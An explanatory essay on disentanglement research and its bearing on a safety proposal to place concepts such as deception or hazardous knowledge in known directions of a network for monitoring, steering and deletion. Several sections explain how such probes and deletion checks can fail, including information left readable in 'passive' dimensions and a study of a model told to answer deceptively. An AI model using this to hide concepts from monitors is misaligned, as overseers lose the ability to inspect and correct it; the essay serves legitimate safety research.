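# What disentanglement research teaches about building safety concepts into separable form

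## What it means for a concept to be separable inside a network

Disentanglement research in machine learning tries to train neural networks whose internal representations keep different properties of the data apart. A representation is the list of numbers (activations) that encodes an input at some layer of a network. The list may hold ten numbers in a small image model and several thousand in a large language model. Treated as coordinates, the numbers place each input at a point in the latent space, where similar inputs tend to lie near each other. A factor of variation is a property of the data that can change while others stay fixed, such as the colour or position of an object. In a disentangled representation, each factor changes only its own part of the list.

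Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, stated the aim in its usual form, which is to separate as many factors in the data as possible while losing little information. In an image, these factors include light sources, shapes and materials, and they mix so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object that is not there. They advised against ignoring factors that the network's present task does not need, because nobody can say in advance what later tasks will need. They left open how to turn this advice into a training objective.

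Between 2017 and 2019, methods such as β-VAE and FactorVAE tried to represent the separate factors underlying data separately inside a network. They used variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from it, and added penalties to make those numbers vary independently. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) then proved that no method can separate these factors using unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Meanwhile, interpretability researchers searched already trained models and found that many concepts lay along directions in latent space. Proposals from 2024 to 2026 return to shaping the model during training, now with a focus on language models and safety. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which follows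 a 2024 framework called gradient routing, assigns a block of parameters to a hazardous subject and sets the block to zero after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into extra "experts", modules that a model activates only for some inputs, and removes them before public release.

The safety proposal behind this work is to choose a few important concepts, such as deception or hazardous biology, and train the network to represent each one in a known place, such as a direction, a dimension or a block of parameters. Everything else is left to organise itself. A monitor could then watch that place, an operator could turn the concept down while the model runs, and a developer could delete it permanently. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) argue in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* that fixing a handful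 of concepts in place should not hinder the rest, because safety-critical concepts are probably a small fraction of what a large model encodes. Their experiments used small networks that reproduce colours, so they did not test this argument in large models.

Three tools recur throughout this work. A linear probe is a classifier that someone trains on a model's activations: it takes a weighted sum of the numbers, w·h + b, and compares the result with a threshold. Steering changes the model's behaviour by altering the activations as it runs, most simply by adding a multiple of some vector v. Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction v of length 1, one subtracts the part of the representation that lies along it:

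h′ = h − (h·v)v

Whatever lies at right angles to v survives untouched. Ablation can also mean setting parameters to zero permanently.

### Four meanings of "separable"

People who call a concept separable may mean any of four things. The concept is *decodable* if a simple classifier, called a probe, can read it from the representation. It is *carried by one direction* if a single vector holds all of it, so that a new probe cannot detect the concept once the vector is ablated. The direction is *exclusive* if it carries nothing else. The direction is *causally used* if altering it changes the model's output in the way one would expect from the concept's name.

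The proposal requires different properties for monitoring, steering and deletion. A monitor needs only decodability, at least while the correlation it relies on holds. Steering works only if the model uses the representation being changed. Clean deletion requires nearly all of the properties, because the deleted representation must contain the whole concept and nothing else, and it must be the one the model uses.

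According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), concepts related to trustworthiness become linearly separable early in ordinary pretraining. Since a probe can already decode these concepts, a training method that aims at separation has to achieve more than a good probe score.

Suppose a layer's representation has two numbers, and that a deceptive text adds (1, 0) to it while a text about finance adds (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap. A later layer detects finance by taking the dot product of the representation with (0.6, 0.8) and responding when the result is above 0.8.

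| Text | Representation | Deception probe, weights (1, −0.75) | Finance reading | Finance reading after ablating (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest, not finance | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deceptive, not finance | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| honest, finance | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| deceptive, finance | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

The probe gives 1 for every deceptive text and 0 for every honest one. Ablating the deception direction (1, 0) makes each deceptive text's activations identical to those of its honest counterpart, so deception is no longer represented. But the ablation also lowers both finance readings to 0.64, which is below the later layer's threshold. That layer therefore no longer detects finance, although a new detector with a lower threshold would.

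Ablating the probe's own direction, (0.8, −0.6) at length 1, leaves the finance readings unchanged but doesn't fully remove deception. The four texts now fall on one line, at 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, with honest and deceptive texts alternating, and a fresh probe still classifies three of the four correctly. The earlier ablation removed deception thoroughly but damaged finance. If finance had added (0, 1), the two ablations would have been identical and would have removed deception without affecting finance. Fraser and Wielopolski ran into the same problem in their colour networks, where zeroing the dimension they had assigned to red also ruined cyan until they pushed the other colours off that dimension.

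The best directions for probing and steering also differ in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a continuous family of directions. At one end is the mean difference, which is the average representation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. In the example, with all four texts equally common, this is (1, 0). Towards the other end, the directions increasingly correct for variation among texts within each class, which gives (0.8, −0.6) in the example. They compared directions at an equal side effect on neutral text, so that a direction could not do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probe was not the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

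### Reading a concept and finding what the model uses

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that researchers train the model and the probe in two disconnected steps, so a successful probe shows that a representation correlates with a property but not whether the model's predictions depend on that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already shown that, in synthetic tasks, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

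In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that align with a truth probe also affect a model's answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into thousands of features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of answers (27% with 54 features), against 6% for features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements held out from the ranking, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the evidence that shared features have a larger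 effect looks stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a linear map recovered the truth perfectly, but small doses of steering along the same direction had no effect that changed consistently with the dose. This null result is weaker than it sounds because the model gave truthful answers 0% of the time before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

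This gap can be partly closed. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect, which improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma while largely preserving detection. The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a direction has a causal effect but doesn't carry the whole concept. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity. This second mismatch is more worrying for deletion because a successful steering demonstration would not reveal it.

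### Directions, and how many of them fit

Treating concepts as directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a representation as the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The two-number example follows this rule. There is good reason to expect networks to work roughly this way, because most of their computation consists of linear functions and a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

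Researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in different ways. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version, while the weak one is so loose that almost nothing could refute it. A third version, from Park and colleagues (2024), concerns pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It covers three questions: whether all the pairs share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues unified these three notions under a suitable choice of inner product (the rule for measuring angles), but their theory covers only a model's last layer.

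The choice of concept matters as much as the choice of model. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but in terms the researchers had not tried first. Anyone who plans to assign "deception" a place in a network assumes that the word names something the network can conveniently compute with.

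In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, they stored all five, with the directions arranged as a pentagon.

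The pentagon works because features rarely coincide. If it is regular and one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the far two. The network can zero out negative readings and subtract a little from the rest, leaving only the active feature. The scheme fails badly when two non-adjacent features are active together, because each then has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

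High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks. If it does carry over, it matters for the safety proposal, because dangerous knowledge is presumably rare in ordinary text, and overlap causes the least interference between rare features. Without intervention, training would be unlikely to give dangerous knowledge its own directions.

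Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would split, but the days of the week do not. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days lie in order around a circle, and intervention experiments indicated that models use the circle to do arithmetic with weekdays. Ablating one direction would distort such a concept without removing it. If the seven days were evenly spaced and we ablated the direction at right angles to Monday, Monday would stay in place, but Tuesday would coincide with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday.

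*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that seven separate states in a plane fit the evidence on days of the week better than a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had also thought that positions between the days represented times in between, but mentioning a clock time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. The seven states still require a plane, so a method that reserves places for concepts must be able to reserve subspaces as well as single directions.

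### The missing definition of disentanglement

Disentanglement researchers never agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues worked from the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor of the learned representation, and noted that no formal version of this idea was widely accepted. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) described the same lack of agreement.

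*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of properties. For example, an object on a grid can change its horizontal position, vertical position or hue, each without affecting the other two. Together these changes form a symmetry group, which splits into three subgroups, one for each kind of change. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if it divides into independent subspaces, each of which changes under only one subgroup. Changing the object and then encoding it must also give the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change to the representation.

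This definition allows a subspace to have several dimensions, so it can accommodate weekdays arranged in a circle. With it, we can also predict some failures. Turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order, so no training method can divide three-dimensional rotation into three separate factors.

The weak point is that somebody must supply the split. The mathematics permits splits that mix colour with position, and Higgins and colleagues left the search for natural ones to future work, suggesting that agents might find them by acting in the world. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) reports no known earlier practical method for learning such representations. For deception, even naming the transformation is hard, because an edit that makes an honest text deceptive will usually also change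 what the text asserts.

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes another approach as a way to move past toy datasets. This approach breaks disentanglement into three measurable properties: how many factors each dimension captures, how many dimensions each factor takes up, and how much information about each factor the dimensions contain. These correspond roughly to a concept being exclusive, carried by one direction, and decodable. None of them measures causal use. An autoencoder hardly needs such a measure, because the half of the network that rebuilds the input has only the short list of numbers to work from. In a language model, however, the same information can reach the output through thousands of other dimensions.

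## Separating factors without labels: the methods and the 12,000-model test

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the network behind β-VAE and its relatives, an encoder takes an input x, usually an image, and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution, separately for each dimension, and computes

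z = μ + σε

A second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the image from these noisy values. During training it receives only the *sampled code*, the list of z values, and not the *mean code*, the list of μ values. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the mean code as the representation.

The training loss has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x), the posterior, is the normal distribution that the encoder outputs for x. The prior, p(z), is a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior, and each dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to it. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image contributes zero and gives the decoder only noise. If an image gets μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 in a dimension, that dimension contributes 3.8 nats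 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) compared the dimensions to noisy channels, with the KL term as an upper limit on the information they can transmit.

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. Information becomes more expensive, so the model has to economise. Burgess and colleagues trained both kinds of model on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions, with sudden jumps in places, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. The usual price is blurrier reconstructions.

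To see which factors a model encodes when its capacity is limited, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, a data set of white shapes on a black background, and slowly raised its capacity. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only where the shape was. Its size had appeared by 7.3 nats, its identity by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Because the model was given the true factors, the experiment shows the order in which factors are worth encoding, but not whether a network would find them unaided. AnnealedVAE applies the same idea to a model that has to find the factors itself. It penalises the distance between the KL term and a target C, and raises C during training so that the model can start encoding factors one at a time.

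### The parts of the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the KL term, averaged over the data set, is a sum of three quantities:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

In this formula, q(z) is the distribution of codes pooled over the whole data set, and q(zⱼ) is the pooled distribution of dimension j alone. The mutual information, I(x; z), measures how much information a code carries about its image. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the dimensions are statistically independent. The last sum measures how far each dimension's pooled distribution is from the prior.

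β-VAE raises the price of all three. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected to penalising mutual information more heavily, because the decoder needs that information and a model that has thrown away a factor can't separate it from anything. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on total correlation alone.

Total correlation is hard to compute because it depends on the whole data set. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network, the discriminator. It shuffles each dimension separately across a batch of codes, so a shuffled code might combine the first number from one image with the second number from another. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each dimension but destroys any dependence between dimensions. If the discriminator can tell real codes from shuffled ones, the dimensions must depend on one another, and the encoder is trained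 to remove the difference. β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation directly from the batch.

The two versions of DIP-VAE use covariances, which are easier to compute. The table describes all six methods, based on the losses given in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

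| Method | Change to the VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the whole KL term by β |
| AnnealedVAE | Penalises the distance between the KL term and a rising target C |
| FactorVAE | Adds a penalty on total correlation, estimated by a discriminator |
| β-TCVAE | Puts extra weight on total correlation, estimated from the batch |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance matrix of the mean code towards the identity |
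| DIP-VAE-II | Pushes the covariance matrix of the sampled code towards the identity |

Researchers still build on these losses. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the β weight, the total correlation penalty and the capacity target in one formula, with β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) breaks total correlation down further by repeatedly splitting off the dependence among groups of dimensions.

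Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, as Kim and Mnih pointed out. If the encoder outputs pure noise for every image, total correlation is zero but the code is useless. Total correlation can also be zero when a code mixes factors. If two independent standard normal dimensions encode an object's size and colour, rotating them by 45 degrees produces two dimensions that each mix size with colour but are still independent. A penalty on total correlation therefore does not favour the original code over the mixed one.

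### Why dimensions lined up with factors

Despite this, VAEs often did put recognisable factors on separate dimensions. Chen and colleagues credited the total correlation term. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found a different cause. The encoder adds noise to each dimension independently (the posterior has a diagonal covariance matrix), which most people had treated as a computational convenience.

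That restriction makes some rotations of the code give a lower loss than others. Without it, the decoder could undo any rotation and the loss would be exactly the same. Rolínek and colleagues illustrated this with a decoder that turns two latent values, x and y, into three outputs: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x adds 50σₓ² to the expected squared error (the 50 is 4² + 3² + 5²), while noise in y adds only 3σᵧ². The KL term limits how precise the code can be overall, which in this example fixes the product of σₓ and σᵧ. If the product is 1, the lowest achievable error is 24.5, which the model reaches by encoding x more precisely than y.

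If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both dimensions contain a good deal of x, so both must be encoded precisely. The coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest achievable error more than doubles, to 52.4. At the best rotation, which has an error of about 23.1, the two dimensions change the output in perpendicular directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, picks perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variation they account for. A VAE does something similar in the neighbourhood of each image, so its dimensions line up with factors if the factors change the image in perpendicular ways and by different amounts. If two factors have equally large effects in a linear model, every rotation of them gives the same loss, so training doesn't favour the one that people would choose.

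Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder correlate its noise across dimensions. β-VAE's disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to a plain autoencoder's 0.09. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) later replaced the approximations in this argument with an exact relation between the encoder's noise and the decoder's derivatives. In Allen's linear experiments, models with and without the diagonal restriction fitted the data equally well, but only the restricted models aligned their dimensions with the data's independent components.

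Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested the rival explanation more directly. They kept β-VAE's pressure towards independent dimensions and replaced only the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one. A more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so disentanglement should have improved if independence were the cause. Instead, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a data set of simple rendered scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The 3DShapes baseline varied a lot between its ten runs (standard deviation 0.30), but all five metrics fell on both data sets. The penalties that researchers spent several years refining were probably not the main reason the methods worked.

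### Six methods, 50 seeds

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues trained the six methods in the table on seven image data sets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. (The seed determines chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights.) This produced 12,600 models, which they scored on six disentanglement metrics. Every model had the same architecture and optimiser and ten latent dimensions, so differences in score on a given data set could only come from the objective, the penalty strength or the seed. Their theorem had already ruled out a general guarantee, but real images might still have had enough structure for one of the methods to work reliably.

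No method was consistently best, and the ranges of scores overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues had fixed the six strengths in advance, and they acknowledged that some methods might have done better with other strengths. But testing more strengths would not have removed the variation between seeds.

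This would matter less if one could train 50 models and keep the best, but all the metrics for identifying the best model require the true factors or many labels for them. Quantities that one can compute without labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, showed no clear pattern of agreement with the disentanglement scores.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer from one data set to another. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting that scored highest on one metric and data set, trained a model with that setting and a new seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. When the metric and data set stayed the same, the model with the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% when they switched to a random data set but kept the metric, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when they changed both.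 The 2020 version of the study, which used more than 14,000 models and added a data set of real photographs of a robot arm, found 81.9% when neither changed and 52.7% when both did.

So the procedure works well only where labels are already available, and anyone who has labels could use them in training instead. The same would hold for a developer who hoped that a language model would develop a separate dimension for deception on its own. To find out which training run had produced one, the developer would need texts labelled as deceptive or honest.

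In 2020, Duan and colleagues proposed a way around this. Their method compares models trained from different seeds and prefers those whose representations agree. It assumes there are many ways to scramble the factors but essentially one way to separate them. Locatello and colleagues thought the method might help to select stable settings. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these models share the diagonal posterior and could agree on the directions of greatest variation even where those are not the factors anyone wanted.

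Other researchers changed the bias instead of the selection method. Latent quantisation restricts each dimension to a small set of values, so the possible codes form a grid. Most rotations would move the codes off this grid, which leaves the model much less freedom to mix factors. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines similar discrete codes with FactorVAE's total correlation penalty.

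Simon and colleagues deliberately imposed the constraint that helps VAEs disentangle by accident. They took normalizing flows, a type of invertible network that does not normally disentangle, and penalised them whenever two dimensions changed the output in directions that were not perpendicular. Across 720 models with three, six or nine factors, the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often came close to perfect recovery. The penalised flows did about as well when the factors depended on one another, even though a penalty on total correlation would wrongly push the dimensions toward independence in that case. This is the most encouraging of the unsupervised results, but the data were synthetic and constructed so that the true factors had perpendicular effects. Nobody knows whether concepts such as deception and politeness have even roughly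 perpendicular effects on text.

### Sampled codes and mean codes

In the 2019 study, a stronger penalty made the dimensions of the sampled code less correlated in most of the methods, as intended. But the dimensions of the mean code, which researchers use as the representation, generally became more correlated.

Sampling noise can hide a correlation between the means. *Tuning-Free Disentanglement via Projection* (2019) derives that independent noise leaves the covariance between two dimensions unchanged. But the noise increases each dimension's variance, which lowers the correlation, because correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Suppose two means each have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the data set and a correlation of 0.9, so their covariance is 0.009. If noise raises each dimension's variance to 1, the correlation falls to 0.009. A penalty on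 the sampled code would have almost nothing to correct, although the means nearly duplicate each other.

Dimensions like these are common in VAEs. When the KL penalty for using a dimension outweighs its benefit to reconstruction, the encoder shrinks its means towards 0 and raises its noise towards 1, and the decoder stops using it. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2024) calls such dimensions passive and attributes the poorer disentanglement of mean codes to them. It seems, then, that one can discard the passive dimensions as uninformative.

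In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found that passive dimensions are not always uninformative. They examined 180 trained models of four types and rescaled the passive dimensions to correct for their tiny range. Classifiers could then read several factors from them, including the class label in some models. In identifiable VAEs, which receive the label during training, nearly every passive dimension revealed it, while in an ordinary VAE with the same capacity, classifiers did no better than chance at reading the label from the passive dimensions. The standard tests for whether a dimension is in use all missed this information because they measure how much the dimension varies, not what that variation encodes. A developer who relied on such a test to confirm that a network had dropped a hazardous concept could be wrong for the same reason.

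DIP-VAE-I, the exception, penalises covariance in the mean code directly, and its mean codes did stay uncorrelated. Yet it scored about the same as the other methods on nearly all the metrics, and consistently lower on one. The penalty only discourages correlation between dimensions, and uncorrelated dimensions can still mix the factors. Anyone who adds a separation penalty to a language model will also need to test whether the concept is actually separate.

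## Why labels or assumptions are needed: the impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes that data arise in two steps. First, a random process draws a list of factors z, such as an object's size and colour. Then a second process turns those factors into an observation x, such as an image. The learner receives only the observations.

Their Theorem 1 concerns any z that has d > 1 dimensions and a density that factorises, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ), which means that the factors are independent. For every such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the possible values of z to those same values, with two properties:

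- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

For any set of independent factors, there is a second set with exactly the same distribution, and changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

### The proof

The simplest case is the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, with size (z₁) and colour (z₂) as independent standard normal factors. The new factors are:

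ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new factors are again two independent standard normals. The table shows three objects before and after the rotation.

| Object | Size and colour | New factors | Sum of squares, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.57, 1.13) | 1.6 and 1.6 |
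| larger | (2.2, 0.4) | (1.27, 1.84) | 5.0 and 5.0 |
| different colour | (1.2, 1.4) | (−0.14, 1.84) | 3.4 and 3.4 |

The probability density of two independent standard normals depends only on the sum of their squares, so every object is equally likely under the old and new factors. But enlarging the object by one unit raises both new factors by 0.71, and changing its colour also changes both.

A second world could draw ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ at random, rotate them back by 45 degrees and render the object as before. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies. A learner that devotes one dimension to size and one to colour would separate the factors of the first world but mix those of the second, and it could not determine from the images which world produced them.

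More data would not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest neighbours finds the right answer given unlimited examples. Size and colour seem to us the more natural factors, but that preference is an inductive bias, and the learner has to get it from somewhere other than the distribution of images.

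Normal distributions are a special case because rotation leaves them unchanged. If both factors are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, they fill a square, and a rotated square no longer fits its old outline. The general proof avoids this problem by converting the factors to normal variables, rotating those and converting back:

f(u) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(u))))

F converts each factor to its percentile, Φ⁻¹ converts percentiles to standard normal values, and A is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. Φ and F⁻¹ then undo the two conversions. For the uniform factors (0.9, 0.6), which are already percentiles, the normal values are (1.28, 0.25). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.73, 1.09), and converting back gives (0.77, 0.86). If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.6, the result is (0.43, 0.57), so changing one original factor changes both new ones.

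The same construction works in any number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, A can have 0.8 along its diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. Locatello and colleagues call the old and new factors "completely entangled", but the theorem's condition is weaker than this suggests. A one-degree rotation also satisfies it, even though each new factor is almost identical to an old one. The theorem is still damaging because the data can't rule out the 45-degree rotation either.

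### The older result in independent component analysis

Statisticians had met this problem decades earlier. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as two speakers' voices from two microphones. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) recounts Comon's 1994 result that, if the mixing is linear, the sources can be recovered up to their order and scale provided at most one of them is Gaussian (normally distributed). With several Gaussian sources, the undetectable rotation returns. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti trace this problem to classical factor analysis.

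Non-Gaussian sources help because a learner can detect when they have been rotated. Two independent sources that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one reaches its maximum of 1.41, the other must be 0. A learner can use this dependence to find the rotation and undo it. The function f in Theorem 1 cannot be detected this way because it also bends the square, which a linear model does not allow.

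Once the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, independence is no longer enough. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* credits the first counterexample to Darmois, in 1952, and describes Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result as a slight generalisation and Theorem 1 as a slight variation. Darmois's construction takes two recordings, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = the percentile of x₁ among all observations

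y₂ = the percentile of x₂ among observations with the same x₁

Whatever x₁ is, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the two outputs are independent. But y₁ is the first microphone's recording, rescaled, so it still contains both voices. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that taking the recordings in a different order gives a different solution. A method that looks only for independent outputs could therefore return either rescaled recording as a "source".

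In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) lists what Theorem 1 adds to the 1999 result. The theorem allows noise between the factors and the observation, and observations with more dimensions than there are factors, as images have. It also constructs alternatives that mix every factor with every other, whereas the 1999 result showed only that alternatives exist.

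### Structure that real data might have

Theorem 1 covers arbitrary ways of generating data from independent factors. (Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove it.) Real images come from one particular process, which may have a structure that a learner can exploit.

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) considers local isometry, which requires that a small change in the factors produce an equally large change in the observation, whichever factors change. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the observation with respect to the factors, the condition is JᵀJ = I. A white square moving across a black background satisfies it up to a constant factor, because a small shift changes about the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

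Local isometry rules out the bending in f, since bending stretches some distances and shrinks others. It doesn't rule out rotations, which preserve distances, but rotations can be detected when the factors are non-Gaussian. Under these two assumptions, Horan and colleagues proved that two existing algorithms, run in sequence, recover the factors from unlimited data. The first finds distance-preserving coordinates, which match the true factors up to a linear map, and the second applies linear ICA to those coordinates.

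They tested this on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images from the image generator StyleGAN2, with two factors varying in each set. For cats that varied in pose and fur colour, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The method succeeded on all eight sets and took seconds, while the autoencoders took over an hour and did no better than PCA.

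The test may have favoured the method. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, cite StyleGAN2 as a network whose training already includes something close to an isometry constraint. Three thousand images are also a very dense sample for two factors, and Horan and colleagues warn that this kind of algorithm can give wrong results on sparser data.

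Almost any smooth family of images has some set of coordinates that approximately preserve distances. The key assumption is that these coordinates are the factors we want, and unlabelled data cannot confirm it. For language, it isn't even clear which distance between texts the coordinates should preserve.

Nelson and colleagues relaxed the condition to let distances stretch or shrink by a limited amount, then applied ICA to the code of an ordinary autoencoder. Averaged over four image data sets, a score for how far each dimension encodes only one factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. On photographs of a real robot arm, the method scored only 0.44, below β-TCVAE's 0.51. They used labels to select the models, so these are best-case figures.

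Their most realistic test used microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory batches can hide the effect of switching off a gene. They trained classifiers to detect that effect and tested them on batches held out from training. For one gene, the score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.692 after removing correlations between its dimensions and 0.709 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.678, so the choice of axes made a small difference.

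Simon and colleagues need the factors' effects on the data to be perpendicular, but not equally large. They also need the factors to be independent, with at most one Gaussian. They present their proof as a direct challenge to the impossibility result, but this overstates the disagreement, because Theorem 1 shows that some assumption is necessary and they make one. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also relies on how factors affect the data, and its results hold for a wide range of factor distributions.

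### Labels for a few concepts

Theorem 1 also assumes that the learner has no labels. Locatello reports that imprecise labels for just 0.01 to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven image data sets. The safety proposal needs labels only for its chosen concepts.

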